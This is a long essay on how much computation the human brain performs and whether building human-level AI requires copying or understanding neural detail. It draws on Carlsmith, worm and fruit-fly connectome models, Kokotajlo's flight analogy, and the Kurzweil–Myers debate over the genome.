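Sandberg found that imitating even a synapse takes a lot of energy. If the brain has 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the corrected limit allows each of them about 8 million bit erasures per second. Solving the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for one small compartment takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. So if each FLOP erased more than seven bits, an ordinary computer at body temperature would use more power than the brain to solve these equations for every synapse.

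A single operation would almost certainly lose more than one bit. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses between N and N log N bits. For 8-bit numbers, that means 8 to 24 bits, which would reduce the brain's limit to between 3 × 10²⁰ and 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The seven-layer imitation of a neuron, scaled up to the whole brain, needed 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than twice the top of that range.

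The brain probably works far below the limit set by the minimum energy per bit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that synapses and cells use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times that minimum for each bit they handle. If that held for the whole brain, it would process between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. This is close to Carlsmith's range for FLOP/s, though passing on a bit is not the same as performing an arithmetic operation.

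Sandberg also tried to estimate directly how much information the brain loses. In one simple mathematical model of a neural network, each spike destroys about one bit of information about the network's earlier state. If each of 10¹¹ neurons spiked once per second, the brain would lose only 10¹¹ bits per second. He described the resulting bound on the brain's energy use as very weak.

### Why the energy limit isn't airtight

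Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computation doesn't have to erase any. Adding 3 and 4 loses information, because the answer, 7, could also have come from 2 and 5. A machine that kept the 3 along with the 7 could run the sum backwards, and the limit wouldn't apply. Reversible computers, which work this way, could in principle do extremely complex calculations while erasing almost nothing.

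Christiano therefore told Open Philanthropy that energy alone can't strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. He gave the hypothetical example of proteins that multiply large tables of numbers directly. Landauer's principle would require only that the multiplication be reversible, and reversible multiplication is just as useful for deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks.

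Christiano didn't believe that brains compute reversibly. An ordinary chip spends energy to reset each of its parts to a known state before the next step. A reversible machine can't do this, so it has to work correctly whatever state its parts are in, and any stray change could spoil the result. Christiano thought a brain that erased less than one bit for every useful FLOP would be far more impressive than any other biological machinery we know of.

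Biology comes close to the minimum possible energy per operation in one process, building proteins. Christopher Kempes and colleagues (2017) calculated that cells use only about ten times that minimum when they read genetic instructions to assemble proteins, which is several orders of magnitude better than the best supercomputers. This doesn't show that neurons compute with similar efficiency, but it makes the idea of a very efficient brain harder to dismiss.

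A more modest possibility is that slow chemical processes do useful work that a count of erasures would miss. Michael Frank, an engineer who works on reversible computing, suggested in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020* that some of the gradual changes involved in plasticity might release less heat per step than Landauer's limit requires for an erasure. He knew of no good evidence for or against such effects, and thought it reasonable to assume they are small.

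Some physicists also dispute whether the limit's assumptions hold in the real world, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, said researchers are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes.

Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that matching the brain requires more FLOP/s than the energy limit suggests. The argument is a good reason to reject the most extreme estimates, but it doesn't narrow down the rest, because every figure from 10¹³ to about 10²⁰ FLOP/s is below the limit.

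### Few signals and hidden work

Carlsmith assumes that events inside a cell matter only through the signals it sends, but this leaves open how much computation goes into determining when a neuron sends one.

Several of the experts he consulted thought the work must be modest because a neuron handles so little information. If the timing of a spike matters to the nearest millisecond and a neuron fires once a second, each spike carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses would then receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send out about 10. More precise timing would make little difference, since one-microsecond precision only doubles the bits per spike. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist, put the output of a whole person at 10 to 40 bits per second in various tasks that involve movement.

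However, a problem with a short input can take an enormous amount of computation to solve. RSA-240, a number that mathematicians published as a factoring challenge, is about 800 bits long. A neuron with 1,000 synapses takes in that many bits in less than a tenth of a second. Finding the number's two prime factors took about 900 years of processor time, spread over many computers, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ clock cycles at 2.1 billion cycles per second.

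Carlsmith accepted the point but observed that neurons don't seem to be factoring large numbers. The brain's energy limit provides a stronger reply. Divided equally among 10¹¹ neurons, it allows each one about 7 × 10¹⁰ bit erasures per second. Even if the factoring calculation had erased only one bit per clock cycle, a neuron working at that limit would have needed more than 25 years to finish it. Unless neurons use reversible computing, their hidden computation must be far smaller.

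But the critics can make their case with a less extreme assumption. A neuron could do a million operations for every spike it sends and stay well within its energy supply. If every neuron did this, the brain would do 10¹⁷ operations per second. Counting bits in and out doesn't rule this out.

### Noise

The brain's parts are unreliable. Ion channels open and close at random, which can shift a spike by a millisecond or so, and many spikes fail to release any transmitter. Sandberg argued in 2013 that a brain that depended on such small details would behave erratically.

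In a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman (2007), altering one spike out of millions changed the firing pattern of the whole network within half a second. Real brains undergo disturbances like this all the time, yet people don't lose their train of thought. This suggests that thinking depends on something more stable than the exact pattern of spikes, such as the average activity of groups of neurons.

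Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar (2017) also describe evidence, from recordings of living animals, that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. If only those ten quantities matter, a program could track them directly without simulating most of the neurons. Carlsmith thought this could make his estimate much too high, and he would have investigated it first if he had had more time.

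Some of what looks like noise may be useful, though. Neurons often respond differently when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, and Romain Brette (2015) pointed out that the neuron or the surrounding network may have been in a different state each time. Some circuits are also extremely precise. Neurons in the part of an owl's brain that locates sounds respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. The activity of neighbouring neurons may also look simple partly because laboratory tasks are simple. Druckmann told Carlsmith that in many of them an animal chooses between two options.

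Noise in the brain is also better evidence about how precise a model must be than about which mechanisms it can leave out. Random errors tend to cancel when many neurons work together, so each neuron's spikes don't have to be exact. But if a model leaves out an ion channel that makes a whole class of neurons fire less after a long burst, all those neurons will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging won't correct the error.

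### The crab's stomach

About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce the rhythms that work the stomach muscles. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one of the circuits these neurons form, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. Very different combinations produced almost the same rhythm.

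This is encouraging for anyone building a simplified model, because it suggests they don't have to measure each synapse exactly. Carlsmith thought a program might even produce the rhythm without modelling any neurons. But the versions differed only in how much of each component they had. All of them used detailed equations for ion channels, so the study doesn't show that a model could leave them out.

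Marder also warned Carlsmith that the circuit has to do more than produce the rhythm. It must also move smoothly between ways of working, much as a person speeds up from a slow walk to a fast one. The cells' complicated biophysics helps with these transitions, which most computer models can't reproduce. A test of only the steady rhythm would make that biophysics seem unnecessary.

The same worry applies to other successes of simple models. Scientists may report them mostly for circuits that happen to be simple, and report less on circuits where such models fail. Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, had a more hopeful explanation. He thought researchers do best near the senses and muscles because they can measure a circuit's inputs and outputs there, while deep in the cortex they often don't know what a circuit is for.

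Arguments from evolution haven't settled this either. Two of Carlsmith's experts reasoned that the earliest neurons probably did very simple things and that evolution tends to recombine simple parts. Human neurons don't look very different from those of much simpler animals, so most of the brain's added power may come from their number and arrangement. De Schutter thinks evolution works by adding complexity, which suggests the opposite. Jonas told Carlsmith that discoveries elsewhere in biology, such as the roles of RNA that doesn't code for proteins, had made him expect more complexity in cells than he once did.

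Carlsmith noticed that much of the disagreement depends on where people start. Some neuroscientists start with a simple model that has had some success and want a reason to add detail to it, while others start with the full biology and want proof that any part can be left out. The evidence is thin enough that both groups can keep their positions.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The most direct test is to model a whole nervous system and see whether the model behaves like the animal. The obvious candidate is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Biologists published a map of them in 1986 after more than a dozen years of work. But in 2020 Larson, of the OpenWorm project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

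Critics can fairly use this as a warning. If researchers can't reproduce 302 neurons after more than thirty years with the map, 86 billion look a long way off. But lack of computing power isn't the reason. Even if every neuron in the worm needed the seven-layer network that imitates a rat's cortical cell, the total would be

302 × 2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s,

which is less than a tenth of what one V100 chip can do. A simulation as detailed as the one that network imitated would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, within reach of a supercomputer.

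A wiring map shows which neurons touch, but it gives little information about how strongly one affects another, or even whether it excites or inhibits it. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues measured these effects by activating the worm's neurons one at a time with light and watching how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The results differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neuropeptides carried signals between neurons with no direct connection, sometimes in less than a second.

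So the wiring and a simple rule for synapses aren't enough to explain how the worm's nervous system works. The extra signals would add little computation to a simulation, but researchers have to discover and measure them. The worm is therefore much better evidence for the understanding version of the objection than for the compute version.

Mengdi Zhao and colleagues (2024) have since built a model of 136 of the worm's neurons and connected it to a simulated body. The simulated worm could wriggle towards food in a realistic zigzag, which is one of the real worm's many behaviours.

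### Fruit flies

Simple models have done better with fruit flies. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of more than 127,000 neurons, nearly the whole central brain of an adult fly. The team took the connections from an electron microscope map and used software predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether that neuron excites or inhibits others. Every neuron was a simple integrate-and-fire unit with no dendrites. Most of the biophysical settings came from earlier fly studies, and the team had only one number to adjust, the effect of a single synapse on the next neuron's voltage.

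They tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire, more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which fits how real flies curve the proboscis towards food. When the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring.

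Next they compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate each of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, in flies engineered to respond to it. The model had predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them made the fly lift its proboscis. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not activate MN9, 4 also produced some movement.

Shiu and colleagues describe this as more than 90 percent accuracy. That sounds slightly better than it is, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87 percent of the time. The model's positive predictions are a better measure of its success. Of the 11 types it predicted would have an effect, 10 did, compared with about one in eight for types chosen at random. It missed 4 of the 14 types that had an effect.

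The model did less well at identifying which neurons are necessary. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding movements. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond and that eight can trigger MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for the normal response to sugar, but silencing each of these in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than 20 percent in only three cases.

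Some of the failures have plausible explanations. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so an inhibitory neuron can't act by quieting another inhibitory one. That may be why the model missed a cell type called Phantom. It also missed Usnea, which strongly affects feeding in real flies. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. They blocked a gene that these cells need to make neuropeptides, and the effect on feeding was the same as silencing the cells completely.

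Simulating the fly's neurons takes very little computation. Even with Izhikevich's model, which would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain, updating them would take less than 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. The result shows that a model with no dendrites or molecular machinery can predict which cells control a real behaviour, though a fly's feeding reflex is far simpler than human thought.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring among 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detection circuits. They used a very simple model of each cell, and used deep learning to adjust the unknown cell properties and synapse strengths until the network could detect motion in videos. They never trained it on recordings from real neurons, yet its predictions of how the cells respond agreed with measurements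 from 26 earlier studies.

This suggests that knowing a circuit's wiring and purpose can make up for a lot of missing detail. But the training may also have found settings that compensate for mechanisms the model lacks, so the result doesn't prove that the fly's own cells are so simple. The method also worked in a circuit whose purpose researchers already knew, and they don't know the purpose of most of the human cortex.

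Computers can now run much larger and more detailed models than these. In 2025 Rin Kuriyama and colleagues used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, to simulate a whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, including the electrical activity inside each cell. The simulation was an impressive computing feat, but it didn't test whether the model can do what a mouse's cortex does. Shiu's team checked the predictions of their far simpler model against living animals, so that model is better evidence of how much detail matters.

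Neither fly model learns from experience, because the strengths of its synapses stay fixed during a simulation. A real fly can learn within minutes to avoid a smell that comes with a shock. Much of the chemistry that critics point to exists to change synapses, so even if these models predicted reflexes and motion detection perfectly, they would not show how much of that chemistry a brain needs in order to learn.

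## Whether human-level AI requires copying or understanding the brain

Even if losing any part of a synapse's chemistry would make a person less intelligent, the objection to hardware-based forecasts holds only if a machine must also do what that chemistry does. Airplanes are the usual counterexample, since they fly without feathers or muscles.

### The flight analogy

Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) turned this comparison into a detailed argument about transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It begins with two imaginary people, Shorty and Longs, who disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

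Shorty thinks that because the brain is a giant neural network, engineers can reach human-level AI by building giant neural networks. Longs replies that artificial networks differ from brains in several ways. They probably learn by another method, they have no glia and no chemistry inside their neurons, and they don't grow new neurons or find new uses for old ones after an injury. Kokotajlo copied this list from a friend who had read an early draft.

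He then moves the conversation to the late 1800s. Shorty now says that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so engineers can build winged machines that do the same. Longs replies that birds flap and regrow their feathers, while the proposed machines have propellers and fixed wings. Longs also argues that a diagram of bones, muscles and wings may be too coarse to explain flight, which could depend on air seeping between the feathers or on tiny eddies that the bird senses. Many of these differences were real, but engineers still built airplanes.

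Shorty thinks the key variable was how much power an engine produces for its weight, and that once engines matched bird muscle, people should have been able to work out the details within a few years. Kokotajlo guessed this before he had any data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that it was close to bird muscle on this measure. He then hired a research assistant to collect figures for other engines. Those figures show power-to-weight ratios rising over time, with powered flight arriving at about the point where engines caught up with birds. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the airplane but had little effect on which decade it was invented in.

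For AI, Shorty's key variables are network size and amount of training. Training a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime is the equivalent of matching bird muscle.

Kokotajlo also explains why power can make up for missing knowledge. A better engine increases the number of flying machine designs that would work, so an inventor needs less skill to find one, though it wouldn't have made Leonardo da Vinci's design fly. His own example was a crude craft with helicopter rotors and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't steady a helicopter, and Kokotajlo admitted the mistake. This slightly weakens his argument, because the Wright brothers had to solve the problem of control as well as power, and a stronger engine wouldn't have given them control.

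### Why a complicated brain is weak evidence

Kokotajlo next supposes that AI is easy, requiring only a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. He thinks human brains in that world would look exactly as complex as they do now.

A brain ten times bigger would use ten times as much energy and make it harder to move around and to be born, so evolution favours tricks that get more out of a small brain. Ten times as much training would mean a much longer childhood, with more exposure to predators, so evolution favours instincts too. Natural selection already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so elaborate refinements need almost no extra testing. And an animal whose brain could learn anything but had no instincts might not care about surviving or reproducing. Kokotajlo suspects that much of the brain's complexity gives people the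 right desires without adding to their intelligence.

We can express this argument as odds. Let D be the hypothesis that human-level AI needs the brain's detail, and S the hypothesis that a simple design is enough. Discovering that the brain is complicated should multiply the odds of D against S by

P(complicated brain | D) / P(complicated brain | S).

If evolution would produce a complicated brain in either case, this ratio is close to 1. Suppose you start with even odds, and think a complicated brain is certain under D and 90 percent likely under S. Finding that the brain is complicated then raises your probability of D from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. Finding a thousand more proteins in the synapse would hardly change that probability, because you should have expected them either way.

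Kokotajlo says that to improve their case, critics should name a particular feature of the brain, show that AI probably needs it, and show that engineers won't work out how to supply it soon after AI systems have enough size and training. His example is learning from little data. He says critics can't just observe that people need far fewer examples than AI systems do, because airplanes work fine even though a bird that wasted as much energy would die. To make a better argument, they would add that jobs such as running a company offer few chances to practise, that decades of research haven't closed the gap, and that larger networks learn more efficiently but not by enough. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He made up the factual claims because they sounded plausible, and some of them seem false to him.

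Engineers don't seem to need to copy the features of synapses that critics mention most often. Hidden chemical states may well protect memories in the brain, but engineers have other ways to protect stored information. Dendrites make one neuron behave like a small network, and engineers can use a small network instead.

### Where thought may differ from flight

Kokotajlo regards flight as weak evidence because it is only one case, and he wanted someone to study other machines that have biological counterparts. Readers suggested some. Cameras and solar panels support his view, since they do much of what eyes and leaves do without any of their cells. Nuclear fusion is evidence against it. We know of self-sustaining fusion only in stars. An optimist could have said long ago that only temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas mattered, and would have been roughly right, but there are still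 no fusion power stations.

Another difference is that an airplane does only a small part of what a bird does. It can't land on a thin branch in a gusty wind, find its own food or heal a broken wing, and engineers still haven't built a machine that can do everything a bird does. Human-level AI has to do the mental work that people do, which is a much broader target than flight, so its designers can probably skip fewer details. Kokotajlo partly avoids this problem because he forecasts transformative AI, which could be a powerful research tool that is worse than people at many other things. That helps his forecast more than it helps a forecast of human-level AI.

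One reader argued that intelligence may be harder to achieve than flight, since birds, bats, insects and pterosaurs all evolved flight separately, while only one species has evolved human intelligence. But human intelligence may be rare because few animals would benefit enough from a large brain to make up for the energy it uses. Octopuses also evolved complex brains, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Their brains have a very different layout, which suggests that cleverness doesn't depend on the exact arrangement of a mammal's brain. They still have neurons and synapses, though, so they aren't evidence that a machine can do without the chemistry of synapses.

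The objection would also hold if no number of simple parts could replace the complicated ones. Research on dendrites makes this unlikely for single neurons, because networks of simple units can predict the behavior of a detailed model of a cell quite well. But the substitution takes extra computation, and the flight analogy is less help here, since a crude airplane can make up for a bird's finesse only if its engine is strong enough. Kokotajlo's milestone depends on the size of the brain, so it is further away if the brain does more useful computation than people thought. He deliberately left "size" vague and said he was open to being convinced that the milestone was further off than it seemed.

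### Has evolution already found the cheapest design?

Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ operations per second, which led him to doubt that a singularity would come this century. He thought it naive to expect machines to manage with much less, and bases this on how much energy a brain needs. He writes that the number of neurons in each species is almost exactly the number that its diet can support, and that people could feed their large brains only after their ancestors learned to cook. He reasons that the more energy an organ needs, the more strongly evolution should optimise it, so brains should get as much information processing as possible out of their calories.

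He sees signs of this in the brain's structure. It has hundreds of types of neuron, and species whose ancestors separated hundreds of millions of years ago still share some circuits. He compares this to an engineer carefully combining 10,000 different network architectures, and doubts that a simple, general design could do as well. He finds the idea that such a design could especially arrogant because nobody knows how the brain learns.

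Kokotajlo starts from the same fact, that brains use a lot of energy, and concludes that engineers can skip the brain's energy-saving tricks. Both arguments can be right to some extent, because a design that used ten times as much energy might have starved an early human, but a company can pay for the electricity.

Evolution also had to build with cells. A neuron can use only the signals that physically reach it, while a computer can send a correction from a network's output to any of its weights. If the best learning methods depend on such corrections, evolution might never have found them.

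A design can also last for hundreds of millions of years without being the best one. In mammals, a nerve that controls the voice box runs from the skull down into the chest, loops around an artery and comes back up. In a giraffe, this detour is several metres long. The route has persisted because small mutations can't easily replace it, and some brain circuits may have persisted for the same reason.

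Dettmers's argument is more convincing for old abilities such as vision and movement than for recent ones. Evolution has had very little time to optimise the brain for algebra or programming, so there may be ways to do them with much less computation than the brain uses. A pocket calculator has a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power but does arithmetic better than any person.

Dettmers also objects that the promise of better algorithms is unfalsifiable, though it could be proved by finding one. That's a good reason not to base a date on it, but Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts didn't depend on it. They assumed that a machine would use about as much computation as the brain, and the dispute with Dettmers is mostly about how much computation the brain does.

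Dettmers also answered the flight analogy, which he had heard from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He agreed that AI doesn't have to copy every detail of the brain, and said the question was which details to leave out. His own estimate included electrical and chemical signalling but left out gene regulation and most of the protein machinery. He warned that this made the estimate a lower bound, but he had no way to calculate how much the rest would add.

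### The complexity brake

Some critics argue that nobody knows enough about the brain to write the software for human-level AI. The best-known statement of this view is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an MIT Technology Review essay by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, getting the software would require understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain without that understanding, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each of these was unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

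They argued that neuroscience advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries such as that of long-term potentiation. They also thought that progress slows itself down, because each discovery reveals more detail, which requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". They wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

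Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported that Allen and Greaves used a bird as an example too. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because you also have to know how the parts work together. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can use scans to model and simulate systems they don't understand. That may be true once they know how each part behaves, but a scan of the wiring doesn't show that. Biologists have a wiring map of the *C. elegans* worm but haven't been able to use it to reproduce most of what the worm's nervous system does, so the evidence here favours Allen and Greaves.

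P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, had attacked Kurzweil on similar grounds a year earlier. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, complained that Kurzweil never measured how much neuroscientists know, how much they need to know or how fast they are learning it. Calling the growth exponential doesn't show that they will know enough soon, because a penny in a savings account also grows exponentially and won't be worth a million dollars in twenty years. AI Impacts makes much the same complaint about Allen and Greaves. If nobody can measure how much neuroscientists still have to learn, we can't tell from slow progress whether they will learn it by 2045.

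In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman gave the brain's changing responses to identical input as another reason for pessimism.

### A microprocessor under the neuroscientist's tools

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 chip, and the methods failed to explain it. The chip should be much easier to explain than a brain, because the simulation produces the same signals every time it runs the same program. Jonas and Kording also had the complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

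Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by studying animals in which it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent with a chip, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one of the games. But a transistor performs a simple step in a general operation such as addition, and one game may just happen to depend on it, so the result doesn't show that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

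They also looked for transistors that respond to a feature of the picture, much as neurons in the visual system respond to edges. They found some whose activity depended on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although these transistors have no special connection with brightness. When they averaged the activity across regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in recordings of brains. A statistical search for shared patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory, but the researchers could recognise these only because they already knew how the chip worked.

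A brain differs from a chip in ways that might make it easier to study. Neuroscientists also design experiments around ideas about what an animal is trying to do, whereas this study mostly applied standard analyses to a large amount of data. Still, the result is a serious warning that better recordings won't automatically lead to understanding, which supports the complexity brake.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" doesn't show that engineers need to understand the brain to build human-level AI. A programmer who had never seen a 6502, the chip studied in the paper, could play Space Invaders for an afternoon and then write a similar game for a different chip.

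### Building without understanding

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes this distinction in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He agrees with the pessimists that some of the brain's mechanisms may be practically impossible to explain. One of his examples is a circuit that Adrian Thompson designed by artificial evolution in 1996. It had only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for its task, and it apparently relied on stray electrical effects between components. It behaved differently on another chip of the same model. Neurons have many side effects that evolution could exploit, so Byrnes expects some of their mechanisms to be just as strange.

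But he thinks people can understand the useful part of what a circuit does. A circuit helps an animal by exploiting some regularity in the world, and programmers who have identified that regularity can write ordinary code that exploits it too. For example, one line of code can produce a rhythm, even though researchers still can't fully explain how the circuit in a crab's stomach produces its rhythms.

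He applies this reasoning to glia, although he says he knows little about them. Removing them would break many of the brain's computations, because the brain has evolved to rely on them. But he thinks that if glia had never existed, evolution would have produced circuits that did the same things and looked much the same. Someone who accepts this could say the same about many of the proteins in a synapse.

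Byrnes even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than those of a tiny worm's nervous system, because engineers know what they want from human intelligence, such as the ability to hold a conversation or invent a technology. An oddity in a worm's neuron might be an accident, or might help the worm in a situation that arises once in five generations. He suspects that neuroscientists who expect their work to take centuries are thinking of a complete explanation, which would have to account for such oddities.

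Byrnes admits that his optimism is partly a gut feeling and that many people who know more than he does disagree. The crab's stomach circuit also supports his case less than he suggests, because one line of code wouldn't reproduce the transitions Marder warns about. Byrnes is more confident about the cortex, which he thinks uses much the same learning method throughout, than about the brainstem and hypothalamus. An instinct there might have no simple explanation, since it evolved by helping in slightly more situations than it harmed.

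Kurzweil gave Allen and Greaves a similar answer. He argued that engineers can make an artificial pancreas by studying one insulin-producing cell, working out what it does for the body and reproducing that, without simulating everything inside every cell. He thought this would work for the brain because so much of it repeats. In his reply to Myers, he said that the cerebellum repeats a module with four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers accepted the repetition but objected that each neuron is unique and that a brain of identical modules wouldn't work. He is probably right that identical modules wouldn't work, but a program can easily give its units random differences at the start, as artificial networks already do.

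Training is a stronger objection than any of these replies to the claim that human-level AI requires understanding the brain. An engineer gives a network random weights, measures its errors on some examples and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. After enough repetitions, the network can do the task. The engineer understands the procedure but usually can't explain what most of the finished weights do. Allen and Greaves thought that creating intelligence from scratch in ways like this was far from success. Training has since produced systems that write software and prove theorems, so engineers don't need to understand neurons to build machines with those abilities. They might still need to for abilities that training hasn't produced.

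Training uses computation to make up for missing knowledge. It often works best on a network with many more parameters than the task requires, because the spare ones help the network keep improving when it would otherwise stall too early. Researchers also have to invent the type of network and the training method, and nobody can schedule those inventions.

### What the genome does and doesn't limit

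Kurzweil had another reply to critics who call the brain hopelessly complicated, which is that its design has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries at most two bits, and the total is

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 / 8 ≈ 775 million bytes, or 775 megabytes.

Even at one bit per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 16,000 times as much information as the genome. At the precision that Bartol and colleagues measured, they hold about 76,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't set the strength of each synapse separately. They can supply general rules for growing and connecting neurons, but most of the detail has to come from learning and from how neurons grow under those rules, which involves a good deal of chance.

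Learning has far more opportunities than evolution to add detail. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* conservatively assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.3 billion updates in twenty years. Evolution revises the genome about once in that time.

Kurzweil claimed that lossless compression would shrink the genome to about 50 megabytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated those 25 megabytes with a million lines of code. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he gives a range of 30 to 100 megabytes for the compressed genome and calls the brain's design about a billion times simpler than the finished brain.

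The compression claim looks wrong, since even specialised programs need about 1.6 bits per base pair, or 620 megabytes for the whole genome. But the figure of 50 megabytes may be roughly right for another reason. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves only about 8.2 percent of human DNA, or 64 megabytes, and the rest can apparently change without much harm.

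In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers rejected the whole approach. He argued that the genome is a collection of molecular tools and switches, and that the brain's design emerges as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long. At three base pairs per amino acid, the DNA sequence that encodes it contains only 138 bytes of information. But biologists couldn't learn from that sequence that RHEB helps to regulate cell growth by acting on other proteins. They had to discover this by experiment.

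Myers added that predicting how a protein folds from its sequence was an essential first step, and that nobody could do it yet. Ten years later DeepMind's AlphaFold, a trained neural network, largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins without a complete theory of folding. As Myers predicted, though, biologists still can't work out everything a protein does from its sequence alone.

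The two men disagreed less than the insults suggest. As Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted, both accepted that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain by examining the genome. Kurzweil said he had used the genome only to estimate how complicated the brain's design is.

Even that estimate leaves out the cell. A genome can be short because a fertilised egg already contains the machinery to read it, and physics folds the proteins. Anyone who wanted to grow a simulated brain from DNA would have to program all of that, which would take far more than 25 megabytes of instructions and an enormous amount of computation. An engineer who only wants a machine that learns might not need any of it, because liver cells use much of the same machinery, so it's unlikely to explain intelligence.

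Myers also compared the genome to a processor. He wrote that you can't infer from the number of transistors in an Intel chip that it takes little information to make all the games and operating systems that run on it. He is right that a finished brain contains much more information than its genome. But a child gets most of the extra information from experience, and a trained network gets it from data, so a designer doesn't have to write it in either case.

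The size of the genome also doesn't limit how many operations per second a brain performs, since a few lines of code can keep a supercomputer busy for years. It doesn't limit how long it takes to find the right design either, since the number of possible 25-megabyte files has about 60 million digits. Evolution found human intelligence by testing living animals over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers can search much faster and borrow ideas from biology, but knowing that the design is short doesn't tell them how long the search will take.

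## What existing AI systems show about the computation needed

Some programs already do tasks that the brain does, and engineers can count the operations those programs use, so we can test the compute version of the objection. If a system of simple units does a task as well as a person, the task doesn't require the chemistry of synapses. If the system also uses fewer operations than an estimate of the brain's compute allows, the task doesn't require that much computation either.

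The test can't settle anything about tasks that no system can do yet, so a critic can accept every success and still hold that the rest of human thought needs something more. The test also covers only the operations used to run a system, which are a small fraction of those used to train it.

The units in artificial networks are simple, and Carlsmith points out that engineers can often replace their nonlinear function with another and the network still works. If a neuron's firing plays the same role as that function, the exact mechanism that triggers it may not matter much. He adds that neurons could still be doing something very different, but no model with more biological detail has had comparable practical success.

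### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and robot-vision programs do similar work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or some movement there. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second, so the total is

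10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

That allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without modelling any of them. An estimate like this doesn't depend on what happens inside a synapse, as long as the program does the same job as the tissue.

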